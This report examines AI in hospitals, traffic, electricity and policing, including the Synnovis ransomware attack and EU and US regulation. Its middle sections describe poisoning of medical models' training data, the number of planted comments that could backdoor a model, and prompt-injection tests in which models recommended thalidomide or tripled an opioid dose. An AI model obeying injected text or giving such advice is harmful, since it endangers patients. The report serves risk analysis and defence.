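Many hospitals mute further alerts about a patient for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues recommend this in their 2026 study because it reduces the number of alerts. But in Tuttle and colleagues' test, an eight-hour mute lowered the AUC from 0.62 to 0.53. A false alert soon after admission could silence a correct one a few hours later. A hospital that wants to mute alerts should run its local test with muting on.

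Direct figures on how often staff ignore sepsis alerts are harder to find. Mirugwe cites another study for the claim that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13 percent of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. Mirugwe attributes this to the staff's workload as well as to the model.

### How the failure stayed hidden

More than 100 health care organizations still used the first version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan test. Hospitals commonly install such tools without testing them on their own patients, and many may therefore never have known how well theirs performed.

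Staff have little reason to look for missed alerts, especially as doctors often recognize sepsis without help. When a patient dies, staff can attribute the death to the infection. Some patients die even with prompt treatment, so nobody can tell from a single record whether an earlier alert would have made a difference.

The problem may not show up in yearly totals either. Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 patients with sepsis a year and 150 die, including five whom a better alarm would have saved. Chance alone typically changes the number of deaths by about 11 from one year to the next, enough to hide those five.

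Even a careful local test can overlook some of the worst failures, in which both the doctors and the model miss a patient's sepsis. When researchers apply Sepsis-3 to hospital records, they count only patients for whom somebody ordered antibiotics and a culture, a laboratory test for infection, so they leave these missed patients out. To find them, doctors have to read records in which nobody suspected sepsis, as they did for a sample of the patients in Bayesian Health's study.

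## Hospitals under attack: ransomware and misled language models

A sepsis alarm needs laboratory results, and criminals can block them without breaking into the hospital's own computers. On June 3, 2024, ransomware locked the systems of Synnovis, a company that tests blood and other samples for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. Hospitals postponed thousands of operations and appointments, and one hospital group later linked a patient's death to the attack.

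Outsiders can also mislead the language models that now write medical notes and answer patients' questions, but almost all the evidence for this comes from tests.

### The attack on Synnovis

Two National Health Service (NHS) hospital groups, or trusts, King's College Hospital and Guy's and St Thomas', co-own Synnovis with the laboratory company SYNLAB, according to NHS England's *Synnovis cyber incident* (2025). The trusts postponed 814 planned procedures in the first week after the cyber attack on Synnovis, by NHS England's count. Postponements in the second week included 111 cancer treatments, and 46 donated organs went to other trusts, according to Digital Health's *Thousands of appointments postponed since Synnovis cyber attack* (2024). By late September, the trusts had postponed 1,710 procedures and 10,152 outpatient appointments, according to NHS England's *Update on cyber incident*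 (2024).

The attack also strained the blood supply. Before a transfusion, a laboratory normally finds the patient's blood group and matches it with donated blood. Type O can be used when the group is unknown (Jersey Evening Post, 2024), so the hospitals used more of it than usual. Sixteen weeks after the attack, Synnovis was still restoring its transfusion systems, and the NHS was still asking type O donors to book urgently.

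The criminals also copied data from Synnovis and published it on June 20. The company had all its services running again by December 2024, but it needed more than a year to work out which of its customers the data concerned.

### One confirmed death and an uncertain total

In June 2025, King's said that a patient had died unexpectedly during the attack. A long wait for a blood test result was one of several contributing factors, according to the BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death*. Claims Journal's *Cyberattack on UK Health Firm Contributed to Patient Death* (2025) calls this the first known case in which health officials publicly confirmed that a cyberattack had caused or contributed to a death. Earlier deaths may have gone unrecognized.

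The NHS has published or released three counts of other harm:

| Count | Severe | Moderate | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 0 | 5 | 114 |
| January 2025 | 2 | 11 | More than 120 |
| One year after the attack | 1 | 14 | 155 |

The first two counts appear in Digital Health's *Synnovis cyber attack caused two cases of severe patient harm* (2025), and the third in Patient Safety Learning's *Nearly 200 patients harmed in major cyber attack*. "Severe" means long-term or permanent damage to health. The one severe case in the third count led to an investigation at King's, so that patient may be the one who died.

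All three counts depend on staff noticing harm and connecting it to the attack. That is easier for a delayed blood result than for a cancer that grew while a patient waited for a rescheduled appointment. Many health services do not count these harms. After a large attack on Ireland's hospitals in 2021, officials said they had no figures on specific harms, according to Claims Journal.

Statistical comparisons can detect deaths that nobody reported. In 2023, researchers at the University of Minnesota estimated that ransomware attacks had killed between 42 and 67 patients in American hospitals from 2016 to 2021. They counted only patients on Medicare, the public insurance mainly for people over 65, so the full number could be higher. Because the estimate is based on death rates, it cannot show which patients would have lived without the attacks.

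### What hospitals do on paper

Hospitals prepare "downtime procedures" for working without their computers. For a blood test, a doctor fills in a paper form and somebody carries it to the laboratory with the sample. The testing machines may still work, but they can no longer send results to the ward, so laboratory staff write each result down and phone it through or send it by hand. A nurse or doctor then copies it into the patient's paper notes. Each step takes time, and at each one somebody can mix up two patients or misread a number.

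During a ransomware attack, prescribing moves to paper charts, which have no automatic warnings about allergies or drug interactions, so pharmacists and nurses have to catch these problems themselves. Many hospitals keep a recent copy of their records on a computer separate from the main network. Staff can use it to see what a patient was taking before the attack, but it doesn't include any changes made since.

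Hospitals working on paper can keep urgent care going, but only by cutting back everything else. A month after the attack, pathology services were working at 54 percent of their former capacity. At that level, a laboratory that normally tests 1,000 samples a day, 300 of them urgent, could test 540. If it did the urgent ones first, it would have room for 240 of the 700 routine samples, and the other 460 would have to wait or go elsewhere. In practice doctors order fewer tests, which hides part of the shortage, and some of the tests they skip would have revealed something serious.

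When the computers come back, patients' records have a gap until staff have typed in the paper notes. During that time, a sepsis model could score a patient without the latest results, and a language model could write a summary that leaves out a drug given during the outage. A hospital should therefore keep AI tools that read the record off until the record is complete, even if the software is working.

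ECRI, an American patient safety organization, put unpreparedness for a "digital darkness" event second on its list of health technology hazards for 2026. Misuse of AI chatbots came first, according to the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026*. ECRI ranks hazards by urgency, so the order does not mean that chatbots have hurt more patients than outages have.

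### Poisoning a medical model's training text

Language models learn from huge collections of text, much of it from the web. In a January 2025 paper in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues at New York University tested what happens when some of that text is false. They used the Pile, a public collection of training text, and chose 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. They had GPT-3.5 write convincing but false articles, replaced some of the genuine text with them, and trained models on the altered copies.

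TechSpot reports that the researchers first replaced 0.5 or 1 percent of the relevant text with false text. The resulting models gave more false answers on the targeted topics and more harmful ones on other medical subjects. The researchers then reduced the share to find where the effect disappeared. Even when only 0.001 percent of the training text was false, more than 7 percent of the answers contained errors.

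Tangermann, in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation*, quotes the paper's figures for vaccines. The researchers replaced one million of 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words), using 2,000 articles that cost $5 to generate, and harmful content rose by 4.8 percent. If that figure means percentage points and belongs with the 7 percent error rate, poisoning roughly tripled the rate. If it is a relative increase, poisoning added only about one bad answer in 300.

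NYU Langone writes that its researchers injected misinformation into popular models such as GPT-4 and LLaMA 2. That seems to be a mistake, because the passage on LLaMA 2 that TechSpot quotes is a calculation that a similar attack would take 40,000 articles costing less than $100.

The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on five standard medical tests. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* that many such tests use multiple-choice exam questions. If five of a test's 1,000 questions were about vaccines, a model that got all five wrong would lose half a percentage point, which could easily pass for chance. A model that can pick the right answer from a list may also write something false when a patient asks an open question.

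Alber and colleagues proposed checking the model's output instead. Their program picks out medical terms in an answer and compares the claims with a knowledge graph, a database of accepted relations such as which drug treats which disease. In a simulation, it caught 91.9 percent of the harmful content. A buyer would need to know how often it flags sound advice. If one statement in 100 is harmful and the program wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest, about 16 percent of its flags are right. Someone also has to keep the database up to date, or the program will flag new treatments as errors.

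### How an attacker gets into the training data

An attacker usually can't choose what a company trains its model on, but can put text where the company is likely to collect it. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance that a comment posted under a web article would end up in training data. They worked with saved copies of web pages, so they didn't post any false comments online.

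The researchers found comment sections on 3.4 percent of pages. When they put false comments into saved copies of the pages, 71.9 percent survived text extraction, and 5.5 percent of those passed the filters that remove poor material. Together, these rates mean that false comments could get through on about 0.13 percent of all pages.

A success rate of 0.13 percent is small, but an attacker may not need many successes. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes. At 0.13 percent, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 random pages to get 250 successes. If the attacker tried only pages with comment sections, about 6,300 comments would be enough, assuming the sites accepted them.

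However, a backdoor is probably easier to plant than a false belief, because little genuine text contains the rare phrase that triggers it. To plant false claims about vaccines, an attacker has to outweigh all the accurate text about vaccines in the model's training data.

The effect may also fade with further training. Graf and colleagues trained small models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Pfizer over Moderna or the reverse. At a poison share of 0.001 percent, their largest model preferred the favoured company 11.2 percentage points more often than a clean model did. The difference fell to 2.3 points after further training on clean conversations, the kind of training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. The smaller models kept more of the effect at the higher poison shares. But Alber and colleagues found that such training did not repair their models. The risk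 to the models hospitals buy is still uncertain, because the two experiments measured different things and all of Graf and colleagues' models were far smaller than a commercial chatbot.

### Prompt injection in medical advice

To carry out a prompt injection, an attacker only has to put text in a document, message or web page that a trained model will process. The attack can work within seconds and can target one patient. Poisoning, by contrast, requires tampering with the training data before training ends, and it then affects everyone who uses the model.

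In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (*JAMA Network Open*, 2025), Lee, Jun and colleagues tested three small commercial models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. They wrote 12 scenarios in which a simulated patient asks for advice, and ran each three times per model with an injection and three times without. The injected text pushed the model towards a particular treatment. In milder cases it used the patient's own situation to recommend a treatment, such as red ginseng for diabetes. In the most dangerous cases it cited invented research or guidelines, for example to promote thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy.

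| Model | Unsafe advice after injection | Still unsafe two turns later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 of 36 | 30 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 30 of 36 | 14 of 36 |

Overall, 102 of the 108 injections (94.4 percent) worked. Without an injection, the models gave the unsafe advice in only four of 108 conversations. The paper also breaks the results down by severity, but those counts do not match its list of scenarios, so the overall rate is more reliable.

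Claude 3 Haiku refused to recommend thalidomide all three times. In October 2025, Lee and colleagues tried a refined attack on three larger models, using the same scenario. It worked five times out of five on both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and four out of five on Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Greater general ability did not protect those models, but 15 runs of one scenario are too few to rank them. Developers have since released several stronger models, and these results cannot show how well those would resist the attack.

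The way the attack was delivered in this second test also makes its success rate less worrying. Lee and colleagues assumed that malicious code in the patient's browser, such as a bad extension, changed the patient's message before it reached the model. An attacker with that much control might change the answer on the screen instead. The planted text also arrived as part of the user's own message, which a model is supposed to follow. Instructions hidden in a referral letter might work less often, because developers can train models to treat documents only as information.

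False information can mislead a model even when no instruction accompanies it. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a study of nine models, published in February 2026, which found that they can repeat false medical claims placed in realistic hospital notes. A filter that looks for hidden commands would miss such claims.

### Which hospital uses are exposed

Hospitals mostly use language models that somebody else trained, so all their tools share whatever was in the original training data. Outsiders have more varied ways of reaching the finished tools:

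| Use | Poisoned training data | Injected text |
|---|---|---|
| Note-taking | Web text, or false histories in records later used for retraining | Referral letters and other imported documents |
| Replies to patients | Web text, or old messages used for retraining | The patient's message, or pages the model looks up |
| Agents with access to records | Web text, or records used for retraining | Any record, message or page the agent reads |

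Retraining a model on a hospital's own records lets attackers corrupt its training data without using the web. Karolinska Institutet (2026) describes a hypothetical attack in which many people book ordinary-looking appointments and recite scripted medical histories. An AI note-taker writes the histories into the records, and a later model learns from them. This would take far more effort than posting comments, but the false text would be in a source that developers trust.

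Note-taking tools are also vulnerable to injection when they read outside documents. In the autumn of 2025, a researcher at the security company HiddenLayer noticed a doctor using one during an appointment. HiddenLayer's *The Silent Global Breach* (2026) reports that within two hours the company found a serious weakness in the tool, which handled visits by more than two million patients a week. Hidden text in an imported record could take control of the model, whose output went to a faulty PDF generator. Through that generator, an attacker could reach passwords and two weeks of recorded conversations between doctors and patients.

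The faulty PDF program caused much of the damage in that case, and a vendor could fix it without making the model any harder to fool. HiddenLayer, which sells protection for AI systems, does not name the vendor, so its account is hard to check. Despite its title, the account describes a weakness that researchers found, not a theft by criminals.

When a language model drafts replies to patient messages, an attacker who writes from their own account can mostly harm only themselves, provided the model cannot open other people's records. The danger is greater if a stranger or an abusive relative uses a patient's account. A clinician who reads the draft may catch dangerous advice but is less likely to notice omissions.

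Agents can do more harm than models that only write text, because they can also act. Goh and colleagues recommend giving an agent only the access its task requires and having a clinician approve any change to a medication list. They acknowledge that their full set of safeguards still needs testing in real hospitals.

Utah is piloting an AI system from the company Doctronic that renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. In January 2026, the security company Mindgard tested Doctronic's public chatbot by feeding it false regulatory updates. The chatbot then tripled the standard dose of the opioid OxyContin and recommended methamphetamine as a treatment, according to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026).

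Doctronic replied that the Utah system is built differently. According to MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot* (2026), it can renew only existing prescriptions for 190 listed drugs, which exclude controlled drugs such as OxyContin, cannot change a dose, and checks its decisions against outside databases. If that is accurate, the list is an independent limit, although it would not stop the system from renewing a listed drug that a patient should no longer take. Mindgard did not test the Utah version, so the evidence for these safeguards comes from the company and the state.

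The state medical licensing board called for the pilot's suspension. Officials refused, saying that a licensed practitioner still had to approve every renewal in the first phase and that they had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to News From The States.

### Whether anyone has attacked a live hospital model

No malicious attack on a language model used in a hospital appears to have become public by December 2026, but attackers do use prompt injection elsewhere. Microsoft (2026) found real attempts to plant lasting recommendations in the memory of AI assistants through web links that carry hidden instructions. The OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) reports that more than 50 companies were involved, in 14 industries including health. Google and the security company Forcepoint have also found instructions for AI agents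 hidden in ordinary web pages, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

The companies in Microsoft's cases seem to have been trying to attract customers rather than harm patients. But a doctor's AI assistant that had stored such a recommendation could present an advertiser's product as its own medical advice.

The lack of known cases of attackers misleading a hospital's language model is only weak evidence that none have happened. Ransomware criminals make themselves known because they want money, but a model-written note that leaves out an allergy looks like an ordinary mistake even if someone planted an instruction that caused it. To tell the difference, a hospital would have to keep a copy of everything the model read and check it whenever a note turned out to be wrong.

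## What the rules require in each service

A hospital can trace a planted instruction only if it has a record of everything its language model read, but few rules yet require it to keep one. Most of the rules that govern AI in city services predate its use there. Governments wrote them for medical devices, substations and signal cabinets, and have since extended some to cover software that learns. Two recent documents, security advice from nine government agencies and the European Union's binding AI Act, apply across several services.

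### Advice from nine agencies

On December 3, 2025, agencies from the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand issued joint guidance, CISA and ASD's ACSC's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). It has four principles:

1. Understand AI, including how it fails and how staff may come to depend on it.
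2. Consider whether AI suits the task at all, and what risks its data and vendors bring.
3. Decide who is responsible for the AI, and test it away from live equipment first.
4. Build in oversight and failsafes, so that the AI can fail without stopping the service.

An AI system that forecasts demand needs readings from the control network. Letting it log in and fetch them is easy, but an intruder who took over the AI could then use the same connection to reach the switches. CISA and ASD's ACSC therefore prefer that the control network push data out, by one-way transfer where possible, and give nothing outside it persistent access.

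That works for software that forecasts or advises, but an adaptive traffic signal has to send commands back to the lamps. The agencies want operators to limit what AI can do without human involvement when it controls equipment. They suggest using safety thresholds or a second sensor to trigger human intervention. Nobody could approve every decision of a signal that replans every few seconds, so operators would have to rely mostly on the thresholds.

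Operators should also set a performance threshold below which they return to non-AI control. In the Swiss forecasting experiment, the attacks raised the average error to at least 9 percent. An operator who switched to an older method whenever a day's error passed 5 percent would probably have reacted on the first day. This would shorten such an attack, but the false forecast would already have determined which power stations ran that day, and the older method would need temperatures from another source.

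Some control devices now come with AI built in, so an operator can acquire AI without seeking it. The agencies advise operators to negotiate contracts that let them disable AI features and to ask whether the product can run without a constant internet connection. Vendors should also tell customers about any signs they find that the AI can give improper advice.

According to the guidance, language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology because they can invent plausible but false information. This is strong advice but not an outright ban. CAISO's tool for checking maintenance requests is compatible with the guidance as long as staff actually make the decisions.

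All of this is voluntary. The guidance covers only physical safety and the security of control systems, not bias or fairness. It would help a city that runs traffic signals or a company that runs substations, but it does not address when a school principal should call the police or how far a doctor should trust a sepsis alarm.

### Which systems the EU treats as high-risk

The AI Act (European Union, 2024, Regulation 2024/1689) bans a few uses of AI and applies most of its other requirements to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because its purpose is listed in the Act's Annex III. It can also be high-risk because it is a product that an outside body must assess under other EU law, such as a medical device, or because it helps keep such a product safe.

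Annex III includes safety components of road traffic and of the electricity supply, AI that evaluates emergency calls, and several police uses. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret these categories, and two accompanying lists, the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* and *Essential Services*, give examples:

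| Service | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signals | Monitoring traffic and adjusting the lights | Analysing traffic without changing the signals |
| Electricity | Detecting anomalies to support decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Forecasting demand |
| Emergency calls | Listening for signs of a life-threatening emergency | Transcribing a call and picking out keywords |

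If used in Europe, the software that controls Bangkok's 74 upgraded junctions could therefore be high-risk, while Project Green Light, which only proposes timings to engineers, probably would not be. Copenhagen's cardiac arrest software would be high-risk even though the dispatcher made the decision. The Commission generally considers that a human check does not change a system's purpose, so a vendor cannot avoid the rules by adding one. That seems right, because the Copenhagen alerts made little difference to dispatchers' decisions and the police response at Kenwood easily bypassed the reviewers.

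The Commission's treatment of electricity is harder to defend. It concedes that a faulty forecast of imbalances between supply and demand could affect the grid's stability, but still excludes such forecasts from the high-risk category because it considers the link to harm indirect. Yet false demand forecasts led to power cuts in the Swiss simulation. The Commission's examples also conflict, because they classify anomaly detection that supports decisions about grid stability as high-risk but exclude anomaly detection that a human operator checks.

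These guidelines were still drafts in September 2026, and the law has changed since the Commission wrote them. Under amendments that took effect in July, software used only to optimize performance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A regulator could use that exception to classify some forecasting systems as safety components, though the Commission's examples suggest they are not.

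Under the draft, AI in traffic or electricity is high-risk only if its user is a "critical entity", an organization that a national government has designated as essential under a separate EU law. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's briefing *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* points out that the same system falls outside the category when an undesignated organization uses it. Two neighbouring towns could run identical signal software and only one be covered. The condition spares small operators some paperwork, but a small town may also be less able than a larger one to test the software itself.

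Police AI qualifies if it assesses a person's risk of becoming a victim or of offending, works as a lie detector, evaluates evidence, or profiles people during an investigation. Remote facial recognition is in a separate category. None of these descriptions clearly covers a camera system that detects guns, because it classifies objects rather than people. A number-plate database might qualify if police used AI to profile drivers from it.

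A sepsis alarm normally comes under the product route, because EU device law requires an outside assessment of most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. AI that only decides the order in which an emergency department sees patients, without making a clinical assessment, is in Annex III. Driverless taxis are also products, but vehicle-approval law governs them, and very little of the AI Act applies to them directly.

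### What makers and users must do, and when

The maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, document how it works and make it keep logs. People must be able to oversee the system and stop it. The maker must also protect it against data poisoning and manipulated inputs, so the attacks on traffic signals and demand forecasts would be relevant tests.

The maker must show that the system meets these requirements before selling it. For most Annex III systems, the maker does this assessment itself. According to Homo Digitalis (2025), a Greek digital rights group, organizations that use high-risk AI must use it correctly, keep it under human oversight and monitoring, and in some cases inform the people affected.

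None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Annex III duties should have begun on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect six days earlier and postponed them. Technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. The dates are now:

| Date | Systems |
|---|---|
| December 2, 2027 | Annex III systems, including signals, electricity, emergency calls and police uses |
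| August 2, 2028 | AI in medical devices and certain other regulated products |
| August 2, 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The rules leave a large gap for older systems. If a company sells one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. A private electricity company could therefore buy an exempt 2027 design in 2032. Vendors would also have a reason not to change an ageing design, even if drift had made it less accurate. A city's traffic department would be better protected, because systems for public authorities must comply by 2030 whatever their age.

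### American hospitals and the FDA

The United States has no general law like the AI Act, so the rules depend on the service. The rules for medical devices are the most developed. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new application when a maker significantly changes a device, which is awkward when a model needs regular retraining.

Since December 2022, federal law has let medical device makers include a "predetermined change control plan" in their application, describing the changes they expect to make and how they will test them. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again. The maker of a sepsis alarm might plan to retrain it on each hospital's patients and release a new version only if it catches at least 60 percent of cases in a local test. Adding a prediction for a different disease would need a new application.

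A separate law, in force since March 2023, covers the security of new medical devices that can connect to the internet. Makers must have a plan for finding and fixing weaknesses, and must give the FDA a list of the device's software components. These requirements could make a bedside monitor harder to hack, but they do not secure the hospital's network or an outside laboratory such as Synnovis.

A 2016 law exempts some software that advises clinicians from FDA device rules, if the clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Epic sold its first sepsis model without FDA clearance. In 2022, FDA guidance listed software that raises an alert for sepsis as an example of a device, and in January 2026 the agency relaxed other parts of that guidance. Tools that only draft notes generally fall outside device law, even though an allergy left out of a note can be as dangerous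 as a missed alarm.

### The American grid and traffic signals

NERC's mandatory security standards apply to a computer on the high-voltage grid if its loss or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. That test is sensible for a relay or a control-room system, but it may exclude a model that forecasts tomorrow's demand, because a bad forecast takes hours to do harm. The Swiss researchers attacked this sort of system.

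The standards apply to city distribution networks only in particular cases, such as when an automatic system can disconnect at least 300 megawatts of customer demand to protect the wider grid. Otherwise, state utility commissions do most of the supervision, though many publicly owned utilities answer to a city council or an elected board instead. In 2024 the commissions' national association published security baselines for distribution networks, but a utility has to follow them only if its state or other governing body adopts them.

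The federal Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices sets detailed rules for what drivers see at a traffic signal, including the meaning and order of the lights, and recommends that the yellow last three to six seconds. Industry standards specify the controller and the conflict monitor, and the manufacturers' trade association has also published a security standard for roadside equipment. A city makes the industry standards binding by writing them into its purchase contract.

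These rules deal well with conflicting green lights, but they do not require a city to test whether adaptive software would hold a green light for cars that do not exist. A city that wants the worst-case test from the I-SIG research has to ask the vendor for it.

### A patchwork for police and emergency calls

No federal law sets accuracy or testing requirements for the AI that local police use. A White House memo from April 2025 sets minimum practices for federal agencies' high-impact AI, but it does not bind city or county police. States and cities have mostly regulated one technology at a time. San Francisco has barred its departments from using facial recognition since 2019. A 2024 Maryland law limits police use of facial recognition to certain crimes and prohibits arrests based only on a match. Since January 2026, California police have had to disclose when AI helped write a report.

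The Maryland law did not protect the students at Kenwood, because the software was used to detect guns, not to identify people. Their protection depended on the school district's own procedure. Consumer law provides a weaker safeguard. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission took action against Evolv, which makes weapon scanners used in schools, over claims about what they could detect. Evolv agreed to let some schools cancel their contracts. Regulators can penalize a company for misleading advertising in this way, but usually only after schools have installed the product.

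AI on emergency calls has even fewer specific rules. In Seattle, the surveillance ordinance came closest to requiring a public review of the live prompts.

### Who has to report a failure

The duty to report depends on the service, and often on whether the failure hurt somebody or involved a break-in:

| AI system | United States | European Union, once the duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signals | No general duty | Maker to the national authority |
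| Police AI | No general duty | Maker to the national authority, if high-risk |
| Emergency calls | No general duty for AI errors | Maker to the national authority or the EU's AI Office |
| Electricity | Utility to the Department of Energy for major disturbances | Maker to the national authority, if high-risk |
| Medical devices | Maker to the FDA, and hospital to the FDA and maker after a death | Maker to the national device authority |

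American medical device makers generally have 30 days to report a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that could cause either if it happened again. They have five working days if they must act quickly to prevent a serious risk to the public. Hospitals have ten working days to report a death to the FDA and the maker, or a serious injury to the maker.

A utility must tell the Department of Energy within six hours if more than 50,000 customers lose power for at least an hour, whether or not AI was the cause. High-voltage operators must also report serious cyber incidents within an hour to CISA and to the industry's information-sharing centre. Once CISA's rule is in force, a 2022 law called CIRCIA will require many other infrastructure companies to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. In 2025 CISA postponed its target for finishing that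 rule to May 2026.

NHTSA has collected crash reports on driverless cars under an order it first issued in 2021, but those reports don't cover a car that blocks an ambulance without crashing. California's AB 1777 requires a hotline that connects firefighters to the company, but the hotline doesn't notify a regulator.

Under the AI Act, makers will normally have 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if someone has died, and two if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. An organization using the system must tell the maker first and then the authority. Under a change the European Union made in 2026, a company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model will usually report to the AI Office, but reports on infrastructure systems and medical devices will still go to national authorities.

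Duties to report accidents depend on someone noticing the failure, which is unlikely when a sepsis alarm fails to go off. Requiring providers to measure performance continuously would reveal more of these failures. The AI Act includes such a requirement, called post-market monitoring, and the Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance and a template for it.

### Common rules or sector rules

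During the 2026 negotiations, the Council of the EU (2026), which represents member governments, reported no support among its members for a proposal to largely exempt medical devices, machinery and some other products from the high-risk rules. It warned that the exemption could lead to inconsistent supervision and legal fragmentation. The proposal responded to concerns raised by the European Parliament.

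Supporters of sector rules, including the trade association MedTech Europe, argue that device makers already have to manage risks and pass an assessment, and that a second set of requirements adds cost but little safety. The European Commission took a similar position in December 2025, when it proposed removing medical devices from the AI Act's direct scope as part of a revision of device law.

As a compromise, the July regulation moved machinery to its own law, which the Commission must update with equivalent AI requirements by August 2028. It kept medical devices under the AI Act, but the Commission must specify by August 2027 where device law already protects people equally well, so that makers can skip the duplicate requirement.

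The best reason for sector rules is expertise. A regulator has to know signal cabinets to specify how fast a conflict monitor should react, and medicine to judge whether a retrained sepsis model is still safe. CISA and ASD's ACSC also note that each infrastructure sector has its own safety states and procedures. But sector rules leave gaps where a product belongs to no particular sector. For example, neither education law nor police law required anyone to test Kenwood's gun detector.

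A law that covers all these services does not automatically close such gaps. Annex III lists specific sectors and uses, and a gun detector does not clearly fit any of them. The list is exhaustive, so it does not cover other uses unless the Commission formally adds them.

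## How the four services differ, and what they share

Whether common rules suit traffic, public safety, electricity and health depends partly on whether the four services fail in similar ways. The answers to the five questions differ a good deal between them:

| Service | What does the AI decide or advise? | Who can influence its inputs? | How fast does an error do harm? | What stands between error and harm? | What happens when the AI is off? |
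|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Sets green lights, drives taxis | Other road users, and anyone who can reach a roadside sensor | Seconds for a crash, minutes for a jam | Conflict monitors and green-time limits at signals, remote staff for taxis | Signals use fixed timings, taxis stop or go back to the depot |
| Public safety | Flags possible guns, prompts call-takers | Anyone in view of a camera or with a phone | Minutes for a police visit, years for stolen records | Reviewers and dispatchers | Guards and call-takers work without it |
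| Electricity | Forecasts demand, checks maintenance requests | Weather services, companies that submit requests, network intruders | Hours for a forecast, seconds if AI controls equipment | Reserves, relays and control-room staff | Staff use older forecasts and check requests by hand |
| Health | Warns of sepsis, drafts notes and advice | Patients, laboratories, and anyone whose documents the model reads | Hours for a missed case of sepsis | Nurses and doctors | Staff watch patients and write notes themselves |

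Traffic signals and power networks have automatic devices that can block some dangerous outputs, while public safety and hospitals rely mostly on people. A traffic signal's conflict monitor works because green lights on two crossing roads are dangerous whatever the traffic, and a simple voltage reading can detect them. No such reading can show that an object is a gun or that a patient has sepsis, so a device that tried to detect either would have to make the same difficult judgement as the AI. Hospitals can still limit what an AI does, for example with a list of drugs it may renew, but such limits cannot detect when the AI fails to give a needed warning.

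### Weak points in all four

Kitchin and Dodge (2019) argue in *The (In)Security of Smart Cities* that smart-city technologies, which cities adopt to manage risk, can make services insecure and brittle. One reason is that all four services need information from sources they do not control, such as drivers, callers, patients and, for electricity forecasts, weather services.

The services also depend on outside suppliers and shared networks. One faulty security update disrupted 911 service in several American states, and an attack on one laboratory company postponed thousands of hospital appointments in London. *NIS360* (Skritaite, Philippou and Komzaite-Kraujale, 2026), a report from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, cites a survey of organizations in critical sectors in which 47 percent were worried about supply-chain attacks, second only to ransomware at 55 percent. A city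 could test its AI models thoroughly and still lose a service to either kind of attack.

Human checks are another shared weakness. They work only if the alert reaches someone, that person has the time and information to judge it, and the decision reaches whoever acts on it. Waymo's remote staff lacked time, Copenhagen's dispatchers weren't given reasons for the alerts, and the principal at Kenwood missed the reviewers' decision. Extra reviewers would have helped Waymo in San Francisco but probably not Kenwood.

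Rare events make these problems worse. Past data include few citywide blackouts, pandemics or record freezes, so a model learns little about them, and testing it on those data may not reveal this weakness. Such events also affect many cases at once, as the San Francisco blackout and COVID-19 did, so requests for human help can peak when staff have the least time to answer.

### How soon someone notices

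A wrong command to a moving car can hurt someone within seconds, while a missed case of sepsis harms the patient over hours. Slower harm should leave more time to correct an error, but only if someone notices the error. Drivers see at once that a traffic signal is dark, but Epic's first sepsis model was on the market for about three years before the Michigan test.

A small fault that stays hidden can do more harm than a dramatic one that is fixed quickly. For example, a traffic signal fault might injure three people before engineers fix it the same day, while a faulty alarm that harms one patient a month would harm 36 if nobody noticed it for three years.

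An attacker's aim also affects how visible the attack is. Attackers who want disruption or a ransom cause failures that staff can see. But a thief copying number-plate records would prefer the system to keep working normally, and someone carrying a gun past a camera wants no alarm, so a city that tests only for sudden stoppages would miss both attacks.

The services also differ in how many people a failure harms. A blackout or traffic jam affects a whole district, and many people complain. A false gun alarm may affect only one or a few students. Average delay is a reasonable first measure of a traffic system because most drivers lose some time. An average is much less useful for a gun detector, because a false alarm may leave one student in handcuffs and most others unaffected. A missed sepsis alarm also affects individuals, but those patients may never learn that it should have sounded.

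### Which services have a safe state

Traffic signals have the clearest safe state, flashing red, which replaces the controller with a rule that drivers already know. TxDOT's *Flashing Operation*, guidance from the Texas transport department, calls for flashing red in every direction after a malfunction. But the flashing can last for hours. After power cuts in San Antonio in March 2026, 36 signals kept flashing red until crews visited each one to reset it, according to KSAT's *Power outages cause San Antonio traffic lights to flash for hours* (2026).

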